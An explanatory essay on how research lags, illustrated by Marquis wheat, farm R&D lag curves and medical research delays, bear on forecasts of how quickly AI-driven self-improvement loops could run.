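# How research lags affect forecasts of AI-driven feedback loops

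## Research lags and feedback loops explained

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they come to do most of it, each improvement could speed up the next. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast this process would run. Its speed depends partly on how long research takes to produce results, a delay that could slow the process, stop it, or only postpone it.

A research lag is the time between spending on research and the effect of that spending on productivity or health. Economists have measured these lags in farming for decades. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) prefer a model in which a year's research continues to affect output for half a century. People who model AI improving AI mostly assume no lag, or almost none. Software and farming are very different, so each assumption may suit its own field. Comparing the assumptions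 requires knowing what a research lag consists of, which a single crop variety can illustrate.

### One wheat variety, from cross to replacement

*Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) divides the life of a new crop variety into research, development, adoption and abandonment by farmers. Marquis, a Canadian wheat, went through all four stages.

The start of a research lag can be hard to date, even with good records, as the history of Marquis wheat shows. In the 1880s the best wheat on the Canadian prairies was Red Fife, which baked well but ripened so late that autumn frosts could ruin it. William Saunders, who ran the government's experimental farms, also had an Indian wheat that matured 21 days sooner but yielded less than half as much. In 1892, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Marquis Wheat*, he sent his son Percy to British Columbia to cross the two. The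 offspring grew as an unsorted mix for a decade. In 1903 another son, Charles, took over the breeding and began sorting them by chewing kernels into dough and keeping the plants whose dough was most elastic, a sign that the flour would make good bread. One of the lines he kept became Marquis. *Experiments with Marquis Wheat* (Ball and Clark, 1916) quotes his admission that nobody can say when the variety originated, since it had probably stood unrecognised in the plots for years.

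In the development stage, Charles Saunders sowed a few pure seeds in a sheltered garden in 1904, ran baking tests in early 1907, and sent all the spare seed to Saskatchewan to be grown. Bill Scowcroft of the Canadian Grain Commission dates the release to 1909. In the seventeen years between the cross and the release, the work had cost money without benefiting ordinary farms. This initial period of research and development is called the gestation lag.

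Part of the lag was time spent waiting for plants to grow, which breeders can shorten. Norman Borlaug, breeding wheat in Mexico decades later, grew two crops a year by shuttling seed between a coastal site and a highland one. Alston and colleagues report that this cut the time to develop a new variety from about ten years to about five.

The adoption lag, the time between a technology's release and its widest use, came next. Farmers had to find out whether Marquis suited their land, and in some places it did not. At Indian Head in Saskatchewan, it averaged 50.3 bushels an acre between 1907 and 1914, against 36.4 for Red Fife, but Ball and Clark show that Red Fife did slightly better at Lethbridge in Alberta. Seed was also scarce, and American farmers did not import a considerable quantity for sowing until 1913. By 1918, nine years after its release, Marquis covered more than 20 million acres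 from Nebraska to Saskatchewan.

By then Marquis had already begun to fail. Stem rust, a fungus, caused heavy losses in 1916, and the study *Identification of wheat stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars from Hebei* attributes that outbreak to the wide planting of Marquis. Breeders at the University of Minnesota produced a more resistant wheat, Thatcher, in 1935, and the trade magazine GrainsWest describes a gradual conversion of Marquis land to it. *Major Gene for Field Stem Rust Resistance Co-Locates with Resistance Gene Sr12* reports that Thatcher dominated the Canadian prairies from 1939. Economists call this kind of decline knowledge depreciation. It has two causes, and Marquis shows both, since the variety became less effective and a better one replaced it.

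The value of the 1892 cross that produced Marquis wheat never faded completely, and Canadian wheat still retains some of it. Charles Saunders predicted in 1929 that any successor to Marquis would be "a descendent who will be crowned", and the biography *Charles E. Saunders* confirms that Thatcher and its rivals all had Marquis in their pedigrees.

### Counting the knowledge in use

Marquis is a famous success, so it is a poor guide to the average result of research. Over eighteen years, the Indian Head farm tried 98 other varieties against Red Fife, and only two lasted the whole period. Those trials also cost money, so economists measure what research achieves as a whole by comparing total spending, including spending on failures, with total results.

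They usually measure results by productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined (land, labour, seed, machinery and fuel). They call this total factor productivity (TFP) or multifactor productivity (MFP). A farmer who harvests 10 percent more wheat from the same inputs has raised productivity by 10 percent, but one who used 10 percent more of every input to get that harvest has not raised it at all.

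The link between spending and productivity is the knowledge stock. This is past research spending added up in such a way that only knowledge now in use counts. The adding up relies on lag weights, numbers that set how much of today's usable knowledge comes from research done one, two, three or more years ago. With three years of weights, the stock K in year t is

K(t) = w₁ × S(t−1) + w₂ × S(t−2) + w₃ × S(t−3)

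where S is research spending and the w's are the weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Research has no effect after one year (the gestation lag), its greatest effect after two, a smaller one after three, and none after that. A field that has always spent 100 a year has a knowledge stock of 100. The table follows two changes from that starting point: spending doubles for a single year, or it doubles for good.

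| Year | Spending, doubled once | Knowledge stock | Spending, doubled for good | Knowledge stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Whether the spending increase lasts one year or is permanent, an auditor who checked after one year would conclude that the extra money had bought nothing. After that, a single year of doubled spending has a temporary effect that rises and fades in proportion to the lag weights. A lasting increase takes three years to have its full effect.

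Real lists of weights can be much longer, and strictly speaking they never end because, as Alston and colleagues point out, people still use inventions as old as the wheel. How the weights rise and fall over time matters as much as how many there are. Economists who study industrial research usually give the newest spending the largest weight. Alston and colleagues think this is fundamentally implausible because it leaves no time to do the research or for anyone to adopt the results.

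Suppose that spending doubles every year. With the same toy weights, the knowledge stock also doubles every year and is always a fifth of current spending. So when a legislature or company sets the budget independently of research results, a fixed lag delays the benefits of steadily growing research but does not lower their growth rate. This reasoning does not directly apply when research effort depends on the results of earlier research.

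### AI research as a loop

Breeders used Marquis as a parent plant for later varieties, but people did the breeding. AI can do some of the research that leads to better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same amount of computing. That model adds to the research done by human staff, and the larger combined effort finds still better algorithms. This loop adds to an older one, present in every field, in which past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find.

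The amount each trip round the loop adds depends first on the returns to research, r. This is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, measured over a period when technology improves at a constant rate. If research input doubles every year, r is one when the efficiency of algorithms also doubles every year, and one half when it doubles every two years. If ideas are getting harder to find, r already accounts for that, because it compares progress with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it.

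Even with high returns to research, a feedback loop forms only if AI's improvement also increases research effort. This effect may be weak if people still have to do much of the work or if there are too few chips for experiments. Loop strength, written R, is the returns to research multiplied by how strongly research input responds to AI's own improvement.

Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms improve by 10 percent more than they otherwise would have, that this raises research input by 5 percent, and that r is 1.6. The extra input eventually yields another 8 percent of improvement, so R is 0.8. The next rounds bring 6.4 percent, then about 5.1 percent, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. If AI did more of the research, so that the first 10 percent raised research input by 7.5 percent instead, R would be 1.2 with r unchanged. The gains would then grow each round, from 12 percent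 to 14.4 percent, then about 17.3 percent, and so on.

The threshold is one. Above it, the loop accelerates even without outside growth in staff or chips. Below it, AI can still speed research up considerably because the loop amplifies the effect of those outside inputs, but progress would gradually slow if they stopped growing.

### Strength and delay

None of those numbers involves a date, so the 8 percent might arrive in a month or in ten years. Generation time, written τ, is the time one improvement takes to go round the loop and raise the productivity of further AI research. Its stages are much like those of Marquis. Someone has to find the better method, try it at small scale, train a new model with it, and give the model to researchers (or other AI systems) who can use it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says that the main wait in improving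 AI software is the training of a new model, although refinements added after training take much less time.

Epidemiologists similarly distinguish how many people each patient infects from how long each infection takes to produce the next. The first determines whether an outbreak grows, and the two together determine how fast.

Two hypothetical loops each start with the same 10 percent improvement. One has a strength of 0.8 and a generation time of a month, and the other has a strength of 1.2 and a generation time of five years. After five years, the weak, fast loop has nearly stopped producing gains, but its total is about 50 percent, compared with 22 percent for the strong, slow one (ignoring compounding). After fifteen years, the strong loop has overtaken it, at about 54 percent, and is still speeding up. Forecasters need to know both strength and generation time, because strength alone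 would mislead them about the first decade and generation time alone would mislead them about later years.

Davidson and colleagues also separate time lags from the size of improvements, writing that AI progress can take off suddenly only if a loop has both short lags and large improvements per round. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on how strongly one quantity responds to another, not on any duration. In simple models of this kind, a delay puts more time between rounds but leaves the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at one.

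The two quantities are harder to separate in practice. Both can change, since AI might help to shorten the delays, and a shortage of chips or data might weaken the loop as it runs. Estimating r from past data also requires an assumption about the delay, since one has to decide how far back to look for the research that produced today's progress.

### The software loop and the wider loop

The loop described so far is the software loop, in which AI improves AI through better algorithms, code and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. The wider loop also runs through chips, power and economic output. For example, AI can help design better chips, or robots can help build more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial route, in which more capable AI earns more revenue or raises the output of the whole economy, and the proceeds pay for more computing.

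The wider loop has more delays. A laboratory that improves its own research tools can start using them in-house. For AI to raise the output of the economy, it must first spread through other firms, as Marquis had to spread through other people's farms, and the resulting income must then be invested in chip factories, data centres and electricity supply. Investors can shorten part of this process by paying for chips in anticipation of later revenue, which is already how AI companies finance much of their spending, but factories still take time to build.

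Davidson and colleagues think the software loop will probably start first and has the shortest lags, but they are more confident that chip production by AI and robots could sustain acceleration. If materials hold out, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design would add to that growth. There is no similar guarantee that doubling software research will double the quality of the software.

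How far the software loop can run on its own is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways it could come to depend on the wider loop. First, experiments require chips, so if the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed, each added researcher may contribute less. Second, some improvements in algorithms may help only when developers train larger models, so they could go unused until enough computing power is available. If either effect is strong, the generation time that matters for AI progress includes the time needed to build and power more chips, however quickly the software improves.

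## How long agricultural research takes to raise productivity

Marquis wheat took 26 years to go from the first cross to covering the prairies. Economists estimate the average delay for all agricultural research, including failures and basic science, by comparing a country's research budget with its overall farm productivity and looking for the delay that best links the two.

### Fitting a lag to farm records

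American records go back far enough to study long research lags. A study by Julian Alston, Matt Andersen, Jennifer James and Philip Pardey, summarised by Alston and colleagues, used figures for farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002 and for public research spending from 1890. The early spending figures matter because, if a research lag can last fifty years, farm productivity in 1949 may depend on research done in 1899.

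Economists can't observe lag weights directly, so they guess a set of weights, calculate the knowledge stock it implies for each state and year, check how closely productivity follows that stock, and repeat with other sets. Yao and Andersen (2010), in *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective*, repeated part of the American study with 64 sets of weights, ranging from research that raises productivity within a few years to research that has almost no effect for decades. For each set, they calculated one knowledge stock from a state's own spending and another from spending by the federal government and other states, because farmers in Nebraska can plant varieties bred in Iowa. They also allowed for weather and for lasting differences between states. They then kept the weights whose predictions came closest to actual productivity.

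Searching through every possible list of fifty weights would be hopeless, so economists only consider curves that a few numbers can describe. Two such curves dominate the work on agriculture, according to Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*

### The trapezoid and the gamma curve

Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson's curve is a trapezoid spanning 35 years. After a gestation lag of about two years, the weights rise in a straight line for seven years, stay level for six and decline for twenty.

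Alston, Andersen, James and Pardey use a smoother curve, the gamma distribution, and let it run for fifty years. The weight on research done k years ago is proportional to

(k + 1)^(δ/(1−δ)) × λ^k

where δ and λ are numbers between zero and one. The first part of the formula grows with k, since older research has had more time to turn into something farmers can use. The second part shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, and eventually it wins. Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013) gives the preferred values as δ = 0.90 and λ = 0.70. The exponent is then 0.90/0.10, or 9, and the weight is proportional to (k + 1)⁹ × 0.7^k.

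Research has its greatest effect on productivity 24 years after the money is spent, when the weight peaks. From year 23 to year 24, the weight is multiplied by (25/24)⁹ × 0.7, or about 1.011, so it is still rising. From year 24 to year 25, it is multiplied by (26/25)⁹ × 0.7, or about 0.996, so it falls.

The same study also produced a much earlier peak. Its preferred equation uses logarithms, so 1 percent more knowledge always raises productivity by the same percentage. When the four economists instead assumed that each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to productivity, the best curve peaked at year 13, which corresponds to δ = 0.80 and λ = 0.75. The table compares all three curves, using the formulas above.

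| | Trapezoid | Gamma, logarithmic equation | Gamma, linear equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest effect | years 10 to 15 | year 24 | year 13 |
| Share of total effect in the first ten years | about a quarter | about 0.5 percent | about a fifth |
| Half of total effect reached by | year 15 | year 26 | year 15 |

Alston and his co-authors preferred the logarithmic version because it fitted the data better and agreed better with their prior beliefs about farm research. But the choice between the two equations moved the peak by eleven years, even though that choice concerns how knowledge affects productivity rather than when.

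### The 2025 comparison

Wang and colleagues compare these curves with those that other economists use, again using long-run American farm data. The industrial curve gives the most weight to the newest spending and typically fades by 15 percent a year, while models of economic growth often assume an immediate effect that never fades. Wang and colleagues reject both, partly because of statistical tests and partly because neither allows for the time it takes to breed a plant.

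Wang and colleagues prefer a fifty-year gamma curve. With it, they estimate that a 10 percent larger knowledge stock raises farm productivity by about 2 percent (an elasticity of 0.21), and that an extra dollar of research brings about 18 dollars of benefits. In their 2023 working paper, they preferred the same kind of curve but estimated an elasticity of 0.28 and benefits of 23 dollars, a large enough difference between drafts to show that the estimates are not precise.

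The "fifty years" in this result is the maximum lag the curve allows, and the formula may put very little weight there. Alston and Pardey, describing the estimates as they stood in 2022, write that the fitted gamma curve happened to be almost identical to Huffman and Evenson's trapezoid. If so, the effect peaked around years 10 to 15, and hardly any remained after year 35. The older gamma curve has the same maximum lag but peaks at year 24, roughly a decade later. For a forecast that takes its delay from agriculture, the peak year, or the year by which half the effect has arrived, is therefore a better figure than the maximum lag.

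Alston and Pardey mention that the industrial curve, with a short gestation lag added, gave "superficially plausible" estimates for American farms. They reject it because of what they know about breeding and adoption. That is reasonable, but it means the case for long lags depends partly on this knowledge and not only on the regressions.

### Why the shape is hard to estimate

Research budgets change slowly. A state that spent heavily on research in 1950 probably spent heavily in 1949 and 1951 too, so it is hard to tell which year's spending produced a later gain in productivity.

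Economists can tell a ten-year lag from a forty-year lag only if spending grows unevenly. If it grew at a constant rate, as in the earlier example of a budget that doubles every year, the knowledge stock would grow at the same rate with either lag, and both would fit productivity equally well, however many years of data economists collected. American public spending on agricultural research did grow unevenly at times, but it rose for most of its history, by an average of 3.8 percent a year after inflation between 1889 and 2006.

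British data have the same problem. In *Modeling the length and shape of the R&D lag*, Thirtle, Piesse and Schimmelpfennig studied British farm productivity from 1953 to 2005. Research spending twelve years earlier, taken alone, accounted for 98 percent of the variation in productivity. But farm size alone accounted for 94 percent, and farm machinery patents for 91 percent, because any two things that rise together for decades will match about this well. The link between research spending and productivity passed further tests meant to rule out coincidence. But a single twelve-year lag explains so much of the variation that very little is left for estimating the rest of the lag curve.

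The British government began cutting agricultural research severely in 1982, and agricultural productivity growth fell from almost 2 percent a year before 1983 to 0.2 percent afterwards. A lag of ten or twenty years can't explain such a quick fall. Either something else happened to British farming at about the same time, or some research pays off much sooner than the standard lag curves allow. Thirtle and colleagues include a variable in several of their equations to account for the break.

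A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and uses data to narrow it, so comparing the range before and after shows how much the data contribute. Baldos, Viens and colleagues (2019), in *R&D Spending, Knowledge Capital, and Agricultural Productivity Growth*, applied this method to American farm research because earlier studies had neglected the uncertainty in the knowledge stock. Their preliminary conference draft, *On the linkages in U.S. public R&D spending, knowledge capital* (2015), reports a peak near year 23 with the logarithmic equation and near year 18 with the linear one. They took their starting ranges from the earlier gamma study, so the agreement with that study on year 23 is weaker support than it looks. In the logarithmic version, the range of plausible values for δ and λ was about as wide after they had used six decades of productivity data as before.

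As another check, Yao and Andersen measured productivity from prices instead of quantities. If farmers become more productive, the price of what they sell should rise more slowly than the price of what they buy. Between 1949 and 2002, American farmers' input prices rose almost eightfold and their output prices only about two and a half times. The best-fitting lag was very similar to the one estimated from quantities. This makes it less likely that a quirk in the productivity figures produced the long lag, but both estimates used the same slowly rising figures for research spending. Andersen (2019) later described data on research investment as typically unavailable, incomplete or poorly measured.

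### Studies that found other lags

Thirtle and colleagues could not fit the gamma curve to data on British farms because their estimation procedure did not converge. A more flexible curve did fit, but its shape depended on which other variables the equation included. When the equation left out patents and farm size, most of the effect of public research came in the later years. With those variables added, the curve was roughly symmetrical and the effect came sooner.

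In one of their equations, the effect of research peaked twice, at three years and at twenty, with no detectable effect from year 11 to year 17, when the standard curves are at or near their highest. They suggest the early peak might come from practical work close to farm advice and the later one from basic biology. The equation they preferred had a single peak and significant effects between years 7 and 21, so the two peaks may be a fluke, although they mention American studies with similar results.

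There is better evidence that the lag depends on who does the research. Jean-Paul Chavas and Tom Cox, economists at the University of Wisconsin, used a method that does not assume how the effect of research rises and falls over time. According to *Payoff Differences From Public And Private AG Research*, from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, private research had its peak effect after 5 to 10 years, while public research had its main effect after 15 to 25. Companies mostly paid for applied projects that would soon yield a product, and universities did more basic science. Thirtle and colleagues also describe an earlier study of South Africa, where researchers concentrate on adapting existing technology to local conditions. The lag there was no longer than nine years.

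The long American estimates can still be right, since they cover public research, including basic research, and average over everything from soil chemistry to advice on spraying. But farming has no single research lag. Applied work by a company that sells its own product can raise productivity in less than half the time that public science takes, and that would be the closer comparison for an AI laboratory.

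### How a short lag inflates the rate of return

Most of the older studies assumed short lags because they had short records. This affects the rate of return, the annual interest rate at which a project's benefits would just repay its cost. (It is a return on money, and differs from the returns to research, r, in the feedback loop.)

Suppose research takes 25 years to raise productivity, but an economist counts only the last ten years of spending. States that spend heavily now mostly spent heavily 25 years ago too, so the economist credits recent spending with gains that came from older spending. The benefits also seem to arrive sooner, which by itself greatly raises the estimated rate of return. A dollar that becomes ten dollars after ten years earns 26 percent a year, but one that takes 24 years earns only 10 percent.

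Alston and colleagues collected estimates from 292 publications. The median rate of return was 56 percent a year where the assumed lag was ten years or less, and 19 percent where it was longer than forty years but finite. The decline is uneven, as studies that assumed 21 to 30 years reported higher returns than those that assumed 11 to 20. The studies also differ in many ways besides the lag. Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998), in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge*, also concluded that arbitrary limits on the lag have probably biased the estimates upward. However, when Alston, Andersen, James and Pardey shortened the lag in their own model, the estimated benefits rose only in some versions.

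The shape of the lag also affects the estimated return on research. Thirtle and colleagues obtained rates of return between 15 and 71 percent from one set of British data, with the highest coming from a lag curve with two peaks. They considered 26 percent the best estimate.

### What happened to single technologies

In 1979 the economist Zvi Griliches advised colleagues to choose the shape of the lag between research and productivity from prior knowledge and "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions". For farming, that knowledge comes mostly from records of when people invented particular technologies and when farmers adopted them. The table gives the rough durations that Alston and colleagues report.

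| Technology | Research and development | Spread among American farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crop variety | 5 to 10 years | often 5 to 10 years more |
| Hybrid corn | at least 10 years, possibly 20 to 30 | 19 years to reach 80 percent of corn land |
| Genetically engineered corn | 10 to 20 years, plus perhaps 5 to 10 for regulatory approval | 13 years to reach 80 percent of corn land |
| Tractors | no clear starting date | about 50 years to go from under 5 percent of farms to almost 90 percent |

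Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, which makes the offspring unusually vigorous. George Shull described the method in 1908 and 1909, but the inbred parents were so weak that seed cost too much to produce. Donald Jones solved this in 1917 by crossing four lines in two steps. Breeders did not produce a hybrid that did well across several Corn Belt states until 1933.

Iowa's farmers switched quickly once they had good hybrid seed. Hybrids covered 10 percent of the state's corn land in 1936 and 90 percent four years later. The country as a whole took until about 1960, largely because a hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop suitable seed for one region after another. Part of the apparent delay in national adoption was therefore time spent on more research.

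Engineered corn spread faster, since seed companies could sell it in all the main corn states at once. One type carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant poisonous to the European corn borer, a caterpillar. Biologists had known of the bacterium since 1901, and farmers were spraying it on crops by the 1950s. Researchers published the gene's sequence in 1986, and Monsanto's scientists put the gene into tomatoes in 1987, but they had no reliable way of inserting genes into corn until 1991. In 1992 Monsanto produced the corn line it would eventually sell. It began field trials in 1993, won American regulatory approval in 1996 and put the seed on sale in 1997. Five of the eleven years between the sequence's publication and the first sales came after Monsanto had produced that corn line.

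Tractors spread even more slowly, though counting them is a little misleading because a tractor bought in 1960 was far better than one bought in 1920. Tractors also paid off best on large farms, which became common only as small ones closed. Electricity needed power lines, but the share of farms with it rose from 7 percent in 1920 to over 90 percent within thirty years.

Alston and colleagues conclude from these histories that the trapezoid is probably too short and peaks too early. They say development takes perhaps 10 to 15 years and adoption at least another 10 to 15, which fits a peak at year 24. The histories make an immediate effect very hard to believe, but they run from the start of each project, while spending continues throughout. Monsanto's first sale of its corn came sixteen years after it set up its molecular biology group in 1981, but only three years after it spent money on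 field trials in 1994. Lag weights average over all this spending, so a typical dollar has a shorter lag than the whole project. Famous technologies also probably take longer than the small improvements that make up much of agricultural research.

The curve has a long tail partly because new varieties descend from old ones. Money spent on wheat breeding before the First World War still had some benefit eighty years later. Pioneer 2375, released in 1989, was the second most popular wheat in the United States by the mid-1990s. Its documented pedigree contains 133 varieties, including Marquis and Thatcher, and breeders or farmers had developed or discovered 31 of them before 1920.

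*Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) argues that models of industrial research should use longer lags too, since invention and adoption take time in any industry. The length of the lag has to be estimated separately for each industry and can't be inferred from farm records.

### Which stages faster breeding can shorten

Breeders now have several ways to save time. With genomic selection, they measure how some plants perform in the field, fit a statistical model that links performance to DNA, and use the model to choose among untested seedlings. In rapid-cycle breeding, breeders cross the chosen seedlings as soon as they flower, without testing each generation in the field. Machine learning can improve the predictions. It can also measure plants from photographs, which saves labour in field trials.

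These methods mainly shorten the time breeders take to choose which plants to cross and keep. A DNA test could have saved much of the decade that Marquis spent in an unsorted mix, if somebody had already measured enough related plants to train the model.

Later stages still depend on the seasons. Plants have to flower before breeders can cross them, however good the prediction. A variety that does well in one year may fail in a drought or catch a new strain of rust, so breeders need trials in several places and years. They also need fresh field data to keep the predictions accurate. Growers must then multiply a few handfuls of seed into enough for thousands of farms. Regulators may want their own evidence, and farmers often want to see a crop succeed nearby before they plant it.

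By Alston and colleagues' typical figures, research and development takes 5 to 10 years for an ordinary variety, and the benefit peaks 15 to 25 years after the first spending. These figures give a rough limit on what faster breeding could achieve. If breeders halved the time for research and development, the peak would come two and a half to five years sooner. If they cut that time to zero, the peak would still take 10 to 15 years to arrive.

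Farmers do not necessarily replace old varieties faster when breeders release more new ones. American wheat breeders introduced about 4 commercially significant varieties a year between 1920 and 1959, and about 19 a year from 1960 to 2003. The average age of the wheat varieties in American fields fell from 32.7 years in the 1920s to 13.2 in the 1960s, but in 2003 it was still about 12, even excluding varieties from before 1900.

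The average lag could also shrink because companies now do more of the research. Křístková (2026), in *Sustainable Productivity Growth in Agriculture*, expects this to put downward pressure on lags, although economists still typically assume lags of up to fifty years. She also warns that estimates from past research may no longer predict future productivity, because research priorities have shifted toward goals such as organic farming and using fewer chemicals.

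The regressions would be slow to show any speedup in breeding over the past decade, because they fit one set of lag weights to the whole period and the main American study stops in 2002. Thirtle and colleagues note that the lag may have changed even within the years they studied, as biotechnology saved time in the laboratory and stricter safety checks added time before release. They could not tell which effect was larger.

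## How long medical research takes to reach patients

Doctors and research funders often say that a finding takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. In *17 years from research to impact*, Phipps asks whether this is true, starting from a 2011 review by Morris, Wooding and Grant, who found 23 papers that quantified delays in health research. Few were comparable, because they timed different parts of the process.

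### Three ways to get 17 years

Three studies in the review arrived at 17 years, but at least one of these estimates, by Balas and Boren, is uncertain. It covers the time from original research to use in practice, and they calculated it by adding up other researchers' figures for separate stages rather than following any finding the whole way. One of those stages had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range raises their total to as much as 23 years.

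Grant and two colleagues took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the research behind each through four generations of papers, each citing the one before. The papers spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (which keeps babies' lungs open), 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for the other three. These figures end with a publication, so they leave out the time doctors took to change their practice. The third study, a book on the drug industry, measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and its 17-year figure appears to be the top of a range that starts at 10.

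Only one of the 23 papers, Balas and Boren's, covered the time until research was used in practice. The best-known estimate of the total lag therefore adds up stages that nobody measured together. The other papers do little to narrow that estimate, and one traces the electrocardiogram back 306 years.

Doctors do not always wait for research before using a treatment. They widely used lidocaine as a preventive treatment after heart attacks for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Clot-dissolving drugs, which had good evidence, took six years to go from a favourable review to a standard recommendation.

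### Treatments timed stage by stage

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the full histories of seven treatments in heart disease and mental health. They used publications, interviews and, for the two drugs, court records of patent disputes. They measured the time from when somebody defined a treatment and chose it for testing, which for a drug usually means its first synthesis, to when Britain made a national effort to introduce it.

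In between, they marked the start of each new kind of work. In drug trials, Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a much larger group. The first review of all the evidence and the first national policy follow. The table gives the years that Hanney and colleagues found for four of the seven.

| Stage | Amlodipine (blood pressure) | Olanzapine (schizophrenia) | Screening for aortic aneurysms | Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression |
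|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first research in people | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Phase I to Phase II | 1 | 2 | 1 | not applicable |
| Phase II to Phase III | 2 | 5 | 5 | not applicable |
| Phase III, or human research, to first review of evidence | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Review to first policy | 7 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Policy to widespread introduction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 | 49 |

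Amlodipine went from discovery to Phase III in six years and then took another 17 to reach a national policy. Patients did not have to wait that long, since doctors could prescribe it once it was on sale. Part of the delay arose because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes British treatment guidelines, did not exist until 1999.

The stages overlap, so Hanney and colleagues count each one as ending when the next begins. For aneurysms (bulges in the body's main artery), a study that served as Phase II started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but a large randomised trial had already begun in 1989, so they count five years for that stage instead of seven. Adding up the full length of each stage from separate studies will overstate the total wherever stages overlap.

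The choice of starting point matters even more. Olanzapine took 20 years by this measure, but 28 if the count starts with the early research that led to the drug.

Some of the delay was useful. Surgeons operate on aneurysms that screening finds, and some of those would never have burst, so researchers needed a large trial to show that screening did more good than harm. Other delays had little to do with research. Cognitive behavioural therapy spread slowly in Britain partly because there were too few trained therapists. Hanney and colleagues saw more avoidable delay in the discovery stage than later, though they warn against generalising from seven cases. All seven reached patients, so the sample leaves out research that never did.

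### From public money to new drugs

Econometric studies of medicine, like those of farming, include research that failed. The economist Andrew Toole used data on grants from 1955 to 1996 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. He compared groups of diseases over time, allowing for the size of each market and for companies' own research. In *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, he estimates that a 1 percent larger stock of public basic research eventually leads to 1.8 percent more new drugs. At least 17 years pass between the public investment and a company's application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. An earlier version of the study, as described by the innovation-policy group SSTI, found an effect of 2.0 to 2.4 percent and an average lag of 17 to 19 years from funding to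 sale.

This lag is also 17 years. It starts with a grant, often well before anyone has a drug to test, and ends before a regulator has approved one. The full research lag, which lasts until most of the patients who could benefit are in better health, must be longer. It is close to the 15 to 25 years that Chavas and Cox found for public farming research.

The US Congressional Budget Office also expects a slow response. In 2025 it estimated that a permanent 10 percent cut to NIH funding would ultimately reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5 percent, or two a year (Healthcare Economist, *Impact of NIH Funding Cuts on Drug Development*, 2025). The effect would grow over three decades (Common Dreams, 2025). Toole's estimate implies a fall of about 17 percent if the stock of basic research shrank by a tenth. The two calculations do not cover exactly the same spending, but they differ so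 much that the timing of the effect is better established than its size.

Researchers can also trace individual drugs back to public money, but the share they find depends heavily on the method. *Public sector contribution to drug discovery and development* collects patent-based studies, which attribute roughly 7 to 11 percent of new drugs to public or academic institutions. These studies miss unpatented research. Another method is to count related papers. NIH money supported more than 600,000 of the two million papers related to the 210 new drugs approved between 2010 and 2016 or to their biological targets. But a paper about a target may have contributed nothing to the drug, so this method can overstate the public share.

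Studies of the health gains from research usually have to start by assuming a lag. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* describes a British estimate that heart research returned 9 percent a year through better health alone, assuming a lag of 17 years, or 13 percent with a lag of 10 years. Because the 17-year lag was an assumption, the estimate is not further evidence for it.

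### A cross-check from Hong Kong

In 2020 Hong Kong's universities had to document how their research had affected the outside world. Phipps reports the average time between research and effect in 264 highly rated cases. It was 12.2 years in clinical medicine, 13.9 in nursing and related fields, 11 in Chinese medicine and 19 in dentistry. The average of these four figures is 14 years.

These figures are probably too low. According to a briefing from the Department of Health Technology and Informatics at one of the universities, only research from 2000 to September 2019 counted, so no lag could exceed about 20 years. Amlodipine, with a lag of 23 years, would not have qualified. Universities also chose which successes to submit.

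Comparing subjects is more useful because they all faced the same limit. The lag was 7 years in planning and surveying and 15.4 years in biological sciences, which fits the idea that biology is slow. But it was 16.5 years in philosophy, longer than in clinical medicine. Philosophy does not require drug trials, so evidently it can take a long time for somebody to find a use for some research.

### Which delays AI has shortened

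A new drug's research lag has five parts. Researchers think about what to try and test it in the laboratory. Patients then take the drug while researchers wait to see how it affects them. A regulator reviews the results, and then doctors and health services adopt the drug.

So far AI has mainly shortened the thinking and some of the laboratory work. Scientific Computing World reports that companies such as Insilico Medicine and Recursion have cut early-stage discovery from years to months. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) explains that the gains are at this stage because AI does best with plenty of relevant data and fast, reliable feedback, and chemists can quickly check whether a molecule binds to a protein. They already know of more than a million molecules that do, but only thousands of these have become marketed drugs.

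Trials take much longer, nearly 7.5 years on average according to OpenAI. Shaywitz expects AI to help with finding patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators, but researchers still have to follow patients for as long as their disease takes to show a result. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Shaywitz, models equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates. In the model, better success rates helped most, especially around Phase II. Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that drugs found with AI still get stuck at Phase II, as conventional ones do.

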